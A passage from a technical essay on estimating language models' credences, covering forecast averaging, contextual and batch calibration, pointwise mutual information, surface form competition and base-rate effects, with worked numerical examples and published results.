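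The same pull towards the middle helps when the members are overconfident. Suppose the two forecasters see the same clues as before but say 0.9 after a good one and 0.1 after a bad one. Each forecaster is right only 70% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.2. Their average is 0.9 when both clues are good, 0.5 when they differ and 0.1 when both are bad. These averages are perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17. The calibration is perfect only for this degree of overconfidence. If the forecasters said 0.99 and 0.01, the average would still be overconfident, and if they said 0.8 and 0.2, it would be underconfident.

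The calibration gain for text-davinci-003 probably arose this way, so it may show only that the original readings were too extreme. When an averaged forecast is underconfident, Ranjan and Gneiting recommend correcting it with a fitted curve, but fitting the curve requires questions with known answers.

### Crowds with no common credence

If a gain from averaging showed that one credence lay behind the readings, groups of separate forecasters should not gain. They do. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve language models for probabilities on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, before anybody knew the answers. They took the median forecast for each question, which had an average Brier score of 0.20. The models' own scores averaged about 0.23, and the median forecast of the human participants scored 0.19. The median was also better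 calibrated than eleven of the twelve models. (The Brier identity applies only approximately here, because it requires the mean.)

The crowd still did worse than its best member, GPT-4, which scored 0.15 on its own. The crowd also kept the bias its members shared. The forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

Douven repeated the exercise with fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, better than any single model. The models' own scores ranged from 0.273 to 0.413 and averaged 0.342. Averaging helped this much because the models disagreed widely. By the identity, the gain of 0.076 is the average variance of the forecasts for a question, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28. But the mean forecast still did worse than answering 0.5 to every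 question, which would have scored 0.25.

Some of those questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so Douven also used a set of 94 questions that had resolved later. On these, the mean forecast had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. Its Brier score of 0.313 must still have been better than the average of the models' individual scores, because the models disagreed. Averaging can therefore improve the Brier score even when the mean forecast contains no useful information about which statements are true.

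A weighted combination did better, scoring 0.241 on the 94 later questions after Douven fitted a logistic regression on the older ones. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights, though with only fifteen models the rank correlation of 0.48 could be chance. A model's own accuracy hardly affected its weight. The negative weights make it hard to treat the combined forecast as a belief that the models share.

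Asking one person the same question twice is the closest human counterpart to asking one model twice. In a study by Vul and Pashler that *Measuring the crowd within again* set out to replicate, participants answered eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly had to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger for participants who made the second guess three weeks later.

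Averaging with another person's estimate generally works at least as well as averaging with one's own second estimate. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* found that it works better. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, participants made their second estimate from another person's perspective. The average of their two estimates beat the first for 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but it was no more accurate than the average of two people's estimates. We would expect this if two people's estimates share less error than one person's two estimates do. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimates come from a single belief, because the gain is generally at least as large when they come from two people, who have no single belief between them.

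### Agreement between prompts as evidence

Someone who thinks the model does have a credence can accept all of this. Their best reply is that the evidence for a credence is in how the prompts agree, and that a gain from averaging proves nothing because it measures how much they disagree. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions under ten prompts. If it has one degree of belief for each question, the questions with high readings under one prompt should also have high readings under the other nine, and the same belief should account for the agreement between every pair of prompts. Unlike the Brier identity, which holds for any data, this prediction could turn out to be false.

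Agreement can have other causes, though. Two people who both know the answer agree because of the facts, without sharing a mind. Agreement on errors would be stronger evidence, but separate models often choose the same wrong answers too, presumably because they learned from much of the same text. So a model's readings under different prompts should at least agree more closely than different models' readings do on the same questions. Even then, the model might have no belief about any particular question. If it favours familiar answers whatever the question, its readings will still rise and fall together across questions under every wording.

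## Correcting answer bias with content-free inputs

Averaging over prompts does not remove a bias towards one answer that all the prompts share. Contextual calibration tries to correct this bias, and it can greatly raise the accuracy of small or old models. It is much less reliable for estimating a model's credence, because it treats any preference on a content-free input as an error and assumes that the same error affects every question.

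### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues found that three biases cause much of GPT-3's sensitivity to its prompt. Majority label bias makes the model favour answers that appear often among the worked examples. In a fact-completion test with four examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. Recency bias makes the model favour answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common token bias makes the model favour words that are frequent in the training text. In a topic test with 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

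Other models aren't always biased in the same directions. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five newer models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on prompts that alternated positive and negative examples. For several combinations of model and label words, putting a positive example last made the model less likely to answer "positive", the opposite of recency bias.

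In GPT-3, the three biases together usually shifted all the readings in one direction. With one film-review prompt, the readings for "Positive" were so high that the usual cut-off of 0.5 labelled many negative reviews as positive. A cut-off of 0.68 would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly, so the readings already separated good reviews from bad ones. Finding the best cut-off requires labelled reviews, but contextual calibration guesses it without them.

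### Dividing by the "N/A" reading

The method keeps the instructions and worked examples and puts "N/A" in place of the new review. In the example that Zhao and colleagues give, GPT-3 then rated "Positive" at 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". They take the ideal to be 50% each. To correct the reading p_k for answer k, one divides it by the content-free reading c_k for the same answer:

score_k = p_k / c_k

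For a review with a reading of 0.70, the scores are 0.70 / 0.618 = 1.133 for "Positive" and 0.30 / 0.382 = 0.785 for "Negative". Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.59 for "Positive". A reading of 0.618 becomes exactly 0.5, so the correction moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618. In log-odds, it subtracts log(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48 from every reading. (Temperature scaling divides the log-odds instead, so it never moves a reading across 0.5.)

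The method published by Zhao and colleagues determines which answer to choose, but not how probable each answer is. Their general equation applies a softmax to the scores, but to make predictions they compute the scores and pick the largest. Rescaling the scores to sum to one always selects the same answer as applying a softmax, but the two can give very different probabilities.

| Original reading for "Positive" | Scores rescaled to sum to 1 | Softmax of the scores |
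|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| 0.70 | 0.591 | 0.586 |
| 0.90 | 0.848 | 0.768 |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.829 |

With these content-free readings, the softmax can never give "Positive" more than 0.835, even if the original reading was 1. Rescaling seems better for estimating a probability, since it barely changes near-certain readings. But Zhao and colleagues report only accuracies, which depend only on which answer scores highest, so we can't use their results to choose between the two methods.

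"Calibrate Before Use" also tested subtracting c_k from p_k instead of dividing by it. With two answers whose probabilities sum to one, both methods pick the same answer, but with more answers their picks can differ. Subtraction did better when GPT-3 generated free text, choosing among about 50,000 tokens, while division did better for classification.

### The original results

The gains in 2021 were large, especially for the smaller version of GPT-3. With four worked examples, its accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version was already at 93.6% and rose only to 94.3%. Without any worked examples, however, the large version went from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14-class topic test. (The abstract puts the largest gain at 30 points, which this result exceeds.)

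Calibration also made accuracy less dependent on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues drew five random sets of four examples for a news classification test. The standard deviation of the large model's accuracy across the sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3, and its mean accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. But for the small model on a question classification test, the standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

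Accuracy depended on the choice of placeholder. On film reviews with one example, it was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged the content-free probabilities over "N/A", an empty string and the marker some models use for a missing word, which gave 79.0%. All nine placeholders and combinations they tried gave higher accuracy than no correction. This is more reassuring for accuracy than for estimating credence, because different placeholders turn the same original probability into different numbers and the method provides no way to tell which is right.

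Researchers still use contextual calibration, mostly as a baseline. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it with a separate "N/A" prompt for each order of the labels.

### Other ways to measure the lean

Later methods mostly keep the idea of a correction and change how they estimate it. Guo and Yuan point out that, with two answers, most of them amount to choosing a reference point for the log-odds and answering "Positive" only when the reading is above it. (So does pointwise mutual information, which uses the answer's probability without the question.)

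**Domain-context calibration** replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when the input was random English words. When the words came from a set of tweets collected for detecting hate speech, the reading for "hate" was 0.95. They build M random texts of average length and set

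c_k = (1/M) Σ_j P(k | random text j)

with M = 20, then divide by c_k as before. With a content-free reading of 0.95, an original reading of 0.99 for "hate" becomes 0.84, and anything below 0.95 becomes "neutral".

Calibrating with random words from the task assumes that those words contain no evidence about the answer. Over 24 datasets, it improved average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. On three sets of tweets where the bias was strong, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with random task words. Part of the improvement came from dropping "N/A" as the content-free input, since it has a bias of its own. On sentiment tasks, correcting GPT-J with "N/A" made it systematically favour "positive".

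**Prototypical calibration** uses no empty input. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, collect the model's log-probabilities x on unlabelled examples and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, with one distribution for each of the N classes:

P(x) = Σ_n α_n G(x | μ_n, Σ_n)

Here G is the Gaussian density, μ_n and Σ_n are the mean and covariance of cluster n, and α_n is its share of the examples. The method matches clusters to labels so that each label tends to have a high probability in its own cluster. A new example gets the label of the cluster under which its log-probabilities are most likely. For example, if there are two answers and the clusters of log-odds have means of 1 and 3 and equal variances, the boundary is at 2. This corresponds to a reading of 0.88, so a review with a reading of 0.80 counts as negative.

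This works only if the classes form separate, roughly Gaussian clusters. Han and colleagues also drop the shares α_n when they classify, in effect treating the classes as equally common, because class proportions may differ in the test set. Across nine datasets, accuracy averaged 13 points higher than with no correction and 6 points higher than with contextual calibration.

**Batch calibration** is simpler. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the lean as the model's mean probability for each answer over M real test inputs:

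c_k = (1/M) Σ_i P(k | x_i)

The method then divides each answer's probability by c_k, its mean over the batch. The paper describes this as equivalent to subtracting the mean log-probability, which is only approximately true because the logarithm of a mean isn't the mean of the logarithms. Both versions work without labels but assume something about the balance of answers in the batch. For example, if 90% of the reviews are favourable, a high average for "Positive" isn't a bias.

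About ten inputs were enough for good accuracy, whereas prototypical calibration needed more than 500 before its performance stabilised. But ten is a small sample for judging balance. Even if favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common overall, a random batch of ten will split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

**RBCorr** removes this dependence on luck by using labels. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, select a calibration set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer, compute the mean log-probability of each answer over that set, and subtract it:

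corrected log p_k(x) = log p_k(x) − (1/n) Σ_i log p_k(x_i)

A hundred questions usually gave stable results. The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every answer the same average log-probability on a balanced set. This is more defensible than assuming that the model would favor no answer when the input is "N/A", but balancing the set requires already knowing the answers to the calibration questions.

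### When "N/A" matches "N/A"

Contextual calibration can fail badly when the task is to compare two texts. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the label for a match is "entailment". Zhou and colleagues found that when "N/A" replaces both texts, the model favours "entailment", which they attribute to the two texts being identical. This preference is hardly a bias, since a statement entails itself.

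Treating the model's preference for "entailment" on content-free inputs as a bias penalises real matches. If the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90 on the content-free input, calibration lowers a genuine pair from 0.80 to 0.31. On QNLI, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two Google models, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Using random words from the task as the content-free input also worked badly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds spurious relations between the random strings.

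| Accuracy (%), one worked example per class | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 87.9 |
| PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

The failure isn't universal, since contextual calibration improved the larger PaLM 2-L's accuracy on QNLI by 5 points. The correction can do serious damage on such tasks, but the reason is less well established, and the explanation given may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected predictions as biased towards "entailment", but dividing by a high probability for "entailment" should push them the other way.

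Bhatt and Ivanova found a different pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Averaging their results by type of question gives these changes in accuracy:

| Type of question | Accuracy before (%) | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, 4 datasets | 69.5 | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Entailment between two texts, 2 datasets | 49.1 | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Four options, 4 datasets | 60.7 | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

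Contextual calibration was the best method here on paired texts and by far the worst on four-option exam questions. Perhaps an "N/A" question is a poor measure of which letter the model favours when it has real options to choose from. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, no method's average gain exceeded about 4 points on any type of question, so the large gains of 2021 are not a good guide to what to expect from such models.

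### Leans that an empty input does not reveal

Guo and Yuan studied cases where the bias is so strong that the model gives nearly the same answer to every input. When they used "circle" and "square" as the two labels, for example, all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the input. With eight worked examples, this collapse occurred in 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label words to which they could apply a correction. Contextual calibration and random task words each restored a reasonable balance of answers in 16 of the 45. Guo and Yuan also tried a version of contextual calibration for labels that span several tokens, from *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), on 15 collapsed cases, and it fixed none of them.

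Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 cases. Subtracting the mean always leaves some readings above zero and some below, so a fairly balanced result is close to guaranteed. It is therefore weak evidence for Guo and Yuan's interpretation that the bias doesn't depend on the question. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases is more informative, because it shows that the log-odds still distinguished the inputs even though the model's answers didn't. In the other nine, the log-odds held no distinction that subtracting the mean could recover.

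They also compared the size of the lean on content-free inputs with the average log-odds on real inputs. Among the 38 most extreme cases, contextual calibration fixed none of the 18 where the content-free lean was less than 55% of the average, and four of the five where it was at least 80%. For one model, the correction worked with up to 16 worked examples but had stopped working by 24, because the lean on real inputs had outgrown the lean on content-free ones. The lean on a content-free input can therefore be only a small part of the lean on real questions.

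### Training the model to be indifferent

All these methods correct the output and leave the model alone. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, change the model instead. They had GPT-4 write meaningless inputs such as "A message without purpose." and trained RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, to give every label the same probability on them. The training minimises

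L = (1/N) Σ_i KL(U ‖ P_i) + KL(U ‖ P̄)

where P_i is the distribution over labels for input i, P̄ is the average distribution over a batch of N inputs, and U gives every label the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. He and colleagues adjusted only the constants that the network adds in each layer, which are about 0.1% of its parameters.

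The training has to stop early, because a model that gave every label equal probability on every input would minimise L but be useless. For tasks without labelled examples, training therefore stopped after a single batch of 32 inputs. Accuracy on a tweet sentiment test rose from 19.7% to 51.7%, compared with 43.4% from correcting the output. On news topics, the two approaches were about equal, at 54.5% and 54.3%.

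The condition is weak, since even a useless model can satisfy it perfectly. A model's indifference between answers on meaningless text is not evidence that its probabilities for meaningful text are right.

### Corrected readings as credences

A model could have good reason to favour one answer before it sees the question. Fei and colleagues give the example of judging from a medical description whether a patient is sick or healthy. Such descriptions are more often about people with health problems, so somebody who had to guess without reading one should guess "sick". GPT-3's 61.8% for "Positive" could likewise reflect an opinion that most film reviews are favourable. If so, a reading of 0.70 for a particular review already includes that opinion and may be the model's credence, while the corrected 0.59 would be the credence of a model that had seen the same review but had no view about reviews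 in general. If the 61.8% is instead a side effect of the order of the examples, 0.59 is the better estimate. The "N/A" reading is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

This ambiguity hardly matters for accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, removing a lean towards "Positive" tends to improve accuracy whether the lean is an artefact or the model's actual but mistaken opinion. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the correction has brought the reading closer to the model's credence.

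The gain is also weak evidence that the corrected number is the right size. Within one prompt, subtracting the same amount from every log-odds doesn't change how the reviews rank from least to most likely to be positive, just as a bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high still ranks people correctly by weight. We know that an empty scale should read zero, but somebody has to stipulate what a language model should output for a content-free input.

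Even if indifference is the right response to an empty input, the bias might not be the same for every question. Fei and colleagues found that long random texts worked better for correcting long inputs and short ones for short inputs, which suggests that the bias depends on length. Suppose it is 0.48 in log-odds for short reviews and 1.50 for long ones. Subtracting 0.48 from every review's log-odds leaves a bias of 1.02 in the long reviews, so a credence of 0.50 would appear as 0.73. Accuracy might suffer little, because most reviews may be far from the cut-off, but the error in the estimated credence would be large.

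The results of Bhatt and Ivanova also suggest that the lean is not a fixed property of the model. They took the correction from one setting and applied it in another, changing only the dataset, the model or the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded 22% of the time between datasets, and 10% of the time between models and between prompt formats. The criterion is strict, and a transfer can easily miss it by chance when the original gain is tiny. But the average effect on accuracy was also small: 1.3 points between datasets, and close to zero between models and between prompt formats.

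With batch calibration, the corrected number depends on which other questions are in the batch. Suppose a review has a reading of 0.90 and the other three reviews in its batch have readings of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.99. Subtracting the mean log-odds turns 0.90 into 0.49. If the others have readings of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, it becomes 0.92. The model processed the same review with the same prompt both times, so any credence it has about that review can't have changed. If all four reviews in the high-scoring batch are favourable, the correction also makes three right answers wrong by moving them below 0.5.

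RBCorr avoids this problem by fixing the balance of the calibration set, but this relies on facts about the reviews that the model may not know. Suppose a model misses sarcasm and so believes some negative reviews are positive. Its average log-odds for "Positive" would be too high on a balanced set, and RBCorr would subtract the excess. The result would be closer to the truth but further from what the model believes. Training on meaningless inputs has a different problem, because it may change the credence we want to measure.

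The part of the lean that depends on the order of the worked examples is easier to identify as an error. Suppose "N/A" has a reading of 0.70 with the examples in one order and 0.53 with the order reversed. The difference can't reflect an opinion about film reviews, because the examples provide the same evidence both times. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders removes this difference without assuming the model should be indifferent. It leaves a reading of about 0.62, which could still reflect either a bias or a belief.

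## Separating how common an answer is from the evidence for it

A language model gives some answers a high probability whatever the question, because they are common words or phrases. Dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question removes this advantage, and often raised the accuracy of 2021 models. The method is much less promising for estimating a model's credence, because it also removes what the model has learned about how common things are in the world.

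### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to one, so any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". If a model gave 0.60 to "bathtub", 0.02 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.03 to "puddle", it would choose "puddle" even though it gave some kind of bath a total of 0.62. The paper calls this surface form competition. In another example from the paper, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A."

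Summing over paraphrases, as Jiang, Araki and colleagues did, would solve the problem, but somebody would have to list all the wordings. Holtzman and colleagues divide instead:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral stem)

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much a question raises an answer's probability. It is the logarithm of the answer's probability given the question divided by the answer prior, which is its probability without the question. The prior is measured after a short stem, usually the end of the prompt, such as "? the answer is:". Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 after the question and priors of 0.01 and 0.001. The first is more probable, but the second scores higher because its ratio is 10 and the first's is 2.

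To see why this could help with rare wordings, write s for the wording and m for its meaning. The probability of the wording is the probability of the meaning times the share of it that goes to this wording:

P(s | question) = P(m | question) × P(s | m, question)

If the wording's share is the same after the neutral stem as after the question, it cancels in the ratio, leaving P(m | question) / P(m | stem). A rare wording then does not lower the ratio, but the ratio still divides by the prior probability of the meaning.

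### Contextual calibration and the noisy channel

Contextual calibration has the same form, with the "N/A" prompt as its neutral context. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) writes both methods as one formula. The choice of neutral context may matter a good deal. On a question classification test, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 57.2% with the stem of Holtzman and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 38.8% with "N/A", though the two groups may have worded the rest of the prompt differently.

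Noisy-channel scoring turns the problem around and asks how probable each answer makes the question. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) / P(answer) = P(question | answer) / P(question)

P(question) is the same for every answer, so ranking answers by P(question | answer) should give the same order as ranking them by PMI. For the film review "A three-hour cinema master class", Min and colleagues compare the review's probability after "It was great" and after "It was terrible". The full noisy-channel formula would also multiply by P(answer), but they omit this factor because they assume all labels are equally common.

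They tested GPT-2 Large on eleven classification datasets, with four sets of label wordings:

| Mean accuracy (%) | Raw probability | Divided by prior | Noisy channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 43.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| 16 worked examples in one prompt | 38.5 | 48.8 | 58.9 |
| 16 prompts with one example each, readings multiplied | 41.4 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Both corrections helped in every row. But with sixteen examples in one prompt they differed by 10 points, although under Bayes' rule they should pick the same answers. Either the content-free reading is a poor estimate of the prior, or the model's probabilities in the two directions are inconsistent. Neither would be surprising, since nothing in training forces a left-to-right model's probabilities to satisfy Bayes' rule. The difference means that the evidence for an answer, as computed from the model's probabilities, depends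 on which side of the equation one uses.

### Was competition the problem?

Without worked examples in the prompt, dividing by the prior raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On the easy set of ARC science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many right answers in that set are stock phrases, whose scores fall when divided by the prior.

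To test whether competition between wordings explains the gains, they used COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. One item asks whether the bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They reversed each item, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each of the two causes. Because the scored string is then the same in both cases, different wordings can't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the answer about 55 times less probable in the original version but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

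That example is convincing, but the accuracies are less so. If competition was making the raw probabilities less accurate, they should do better on the reversed items. They did for only four of the eight models. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while dividing by the prior gave 89.2% on the original items. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide a benefit. Still, much of the gain from PMI may come from something else.

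Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper bound on the effect of competition. If the two listed answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, all other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if all those texts were synonyms of the second answer, its total would only reach 0.45, so competition can't have changed the choice. They tested six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model had to answer with a letter, nearly all the probability fell on the listed answers. For instruction-tuned models given two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices.

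Accuracy did not reliably rise with the total probability of the listed answers. On the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, the rank correlation between the two across prompts was 0.98 for text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had no instruction tuning. Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed models the options without the question. This raised the total probability of the options from about 0 to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised the total by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. A model can evidently learn from the prompt which strings are allowed without getting better at identifying the right one.

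Dividing an answer's probability by its prior always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, when the prompt did. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend listing the options for instruction-tuned models and not dividing by the prior.

Researchers haven't settled on one practice since. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by the prior on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the hard half of ARC, but uses length normalisation on the easy half, which fits the pattern of 2021. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tries no correction, a length correction and a prior correction, then keeps whichever scores best. This favours the model, because choosing the best correction requires the right answers. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How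 to Evaluate?*, found that scoring the full text of an answer suits small base models, while lettered options become more competitive as models get larger. The scoring rule also affects individual answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only about 60% of the time.

### Removing the base rate

Suppose 5% of patients have a condition, and a test result is four times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the condition and 950 don't. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second get this result, that is 20 patients with the condition and 95 without it. Someone who knows all this should have a credence of 20/115, or about 17%, that a patient with this result has the condition.

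Dividing by the prior gives a score of 0.174 / 0.05 = 3.48 for "has the condition" and 0.826 / 0.95 = 0.87 for "does not". Rescaled to sum to one, the scores are 80% and 20%. They reflect the four-to-one evidence but not the rarity of the condition. If a model's raw reading was 17%, it was right, and the correction changed it to a wrong value of 80%.

This could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark. If the benchmark has 500 patients with the condition and 500 without it, the result appears in 200 of the first group and 50 of the second, so 80% is exactly the right probability that a patient with the result has the condition. Many test sets are balanced this way, and on them the prior-free score will seem to improve calibration as well as accuracy.

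The medical case has a real example in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which ranks possible diagnoses by comparing each one's probability with and without the patient's report, with the stated aim of discounting frequent labels. This seems reasonable for drawing a doctor's attention to a rare condition that fits the report, but it would be a bad way to decide how likely the patient is to have that condition.

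The prior-free score is the right credence in one setting, where the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are drawn at random in proportion to how common they are. Common answers then often appear as wrong options, which exactly offsets their higher base rate. *PromptNCE* (2026) derives this result and uses it to estimate PMI by asking a model to find the true label among distractors. But exam writers choose wrong options because they are tempting, and most questions outside exams come with no options.

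### Word habit and opinion

Ideally, one would divide by the part of the prior that reflects wording and keep the part that reflects an opinion about the world, but the readings alone don't separate the two. The two answers from earlier had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and priors of 0.01 and 0.001. Even if we suppose that the first has only one wording, these four numbers fit two different cases. If the second answer is a wording that the model uses a tenth of the time for its meaning, the meaning has a probability of 0.10 and beats the first answer by five to one, as the ratios of probability to prior, 10 and 2, imply. If the second answer also has only one wording and is rarer in the world, its probability is 0.01, and the first answer should win by two to one.

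Anyone with a full list of wordings could sum their probabilities and wouldn't need to divide. Even the sum has Keeling and Street's problem with "probably". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of "probably heads", which doesn't clearly belong to one event. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) models the probability of a sentence as coming from a message the writer wants to express. But it treats two phrasings of the same event as two messages, so it doesn't separate wording from content either.

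The probability a model assigns to a meaning also isn't the same as a belief about the world. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. Adding up the probabilities of every way to say "green" wouldn't remove this tendency, since it comes from what people choose to mention.

In some cases the prior is clearly habit. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies which numbers models pick when free to choose, and traces the uneven choices to the models' probabilities, not to the way the software samples from them. No number is the correct choice, so the preference can't be an opinion. Wagner and Abend similarly mention findings that models favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. Dividing by the prior seems harmless in such cases if the habit is equally strong with and without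 the question, but its strength may differ. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures a model's reliance on raw word frequency separately for each context, and if that reliance changes between the stem and the question, the division will remove too much or too little.

One could also replace the prior instead of deleting it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a biased prior about a coin but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. If this holds more widely, one could take the model's four-to-one evidence, multiply it by known odds of 5 to 95, and get the correct 17%. This may be a good forecast, but the 5% would come from the user, so the result would be the model's credence only if the model believed the same base rate.

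### Which string, in which context

All of this assumes that the probability of an answer string after a question is reasonably stable. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They asked each model for a short answer and the chance that it was correct, then recomputed the same answer's token probability in other contexts.

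The mean token score was 0.732 in the prompt that produced the answer, but 0.149 in a prompt that contained just the question. The AUROC fell from 0.757 to 0.568, so the change of context also altered which answers ranked highest. Most of the change came from the instructions. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised the mean from 0.185 to 0.562 when the rest of the prompt stayed the same. This looks like surface form competition again. Without the instruction, a model may be more likely to start a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the bare answer. There is also a selection effect, since the model chose answers that were probable in the original prompt.

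The context also affected which measure of confidence looked better. On average, the difference in calibration error between the token probability and the model's stated confidence was 0.304, and changing the context shifted it by 0.287. Changing how the token probabilities were combined shifted it by only 0.05 to 0.06. The context effect appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was small for four of the five main models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter.

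Kim and Kang also scored the benchmark's reference answer in place of the model's own. In the original prompt, this lowered the mean from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC to 0.783. The better ranking is only a weak reason to prefer this score, because the score relies on the answer key. A model tends to give the reference a high probability when its own answer agrees with it, so the score partly measures whether the two match.

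Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't avoid the problem of wording. Kim and Kang found that, on trivia questions, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the reference form of a correct answer than in the first alternative name listed in the dataset, but only 0.074 more than in a plausible wrong answer. The models were therefore slightly more confident in the wrong answer than in the correct answer under its alternative name. The reference form is also the one the models usually write themselves, so familiarity with the string probably explains much of the difference. A credence shouldn't depend on which of two names somebody uses, unless the model doesn't know that they refer to the same thing. That may sometimes be the case with obscure names and fairly small models, and the lower confidence would then reflect what the model believes.

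## Recalibration with labelled data and whose probability results

Recalibration uses questions with known answers to estimate how often a model is right at each level of confidence, then adjusts the model's measured probabilities to match. It often improves calibration more than averaging over paraphrases does, and fitting a single parameter can be enough. But the corrected probability is generally a poor estimate of the model's credence, because it depends on an answer key the model didn't have and on which questions the key covers.

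### Three ways to fit the correction

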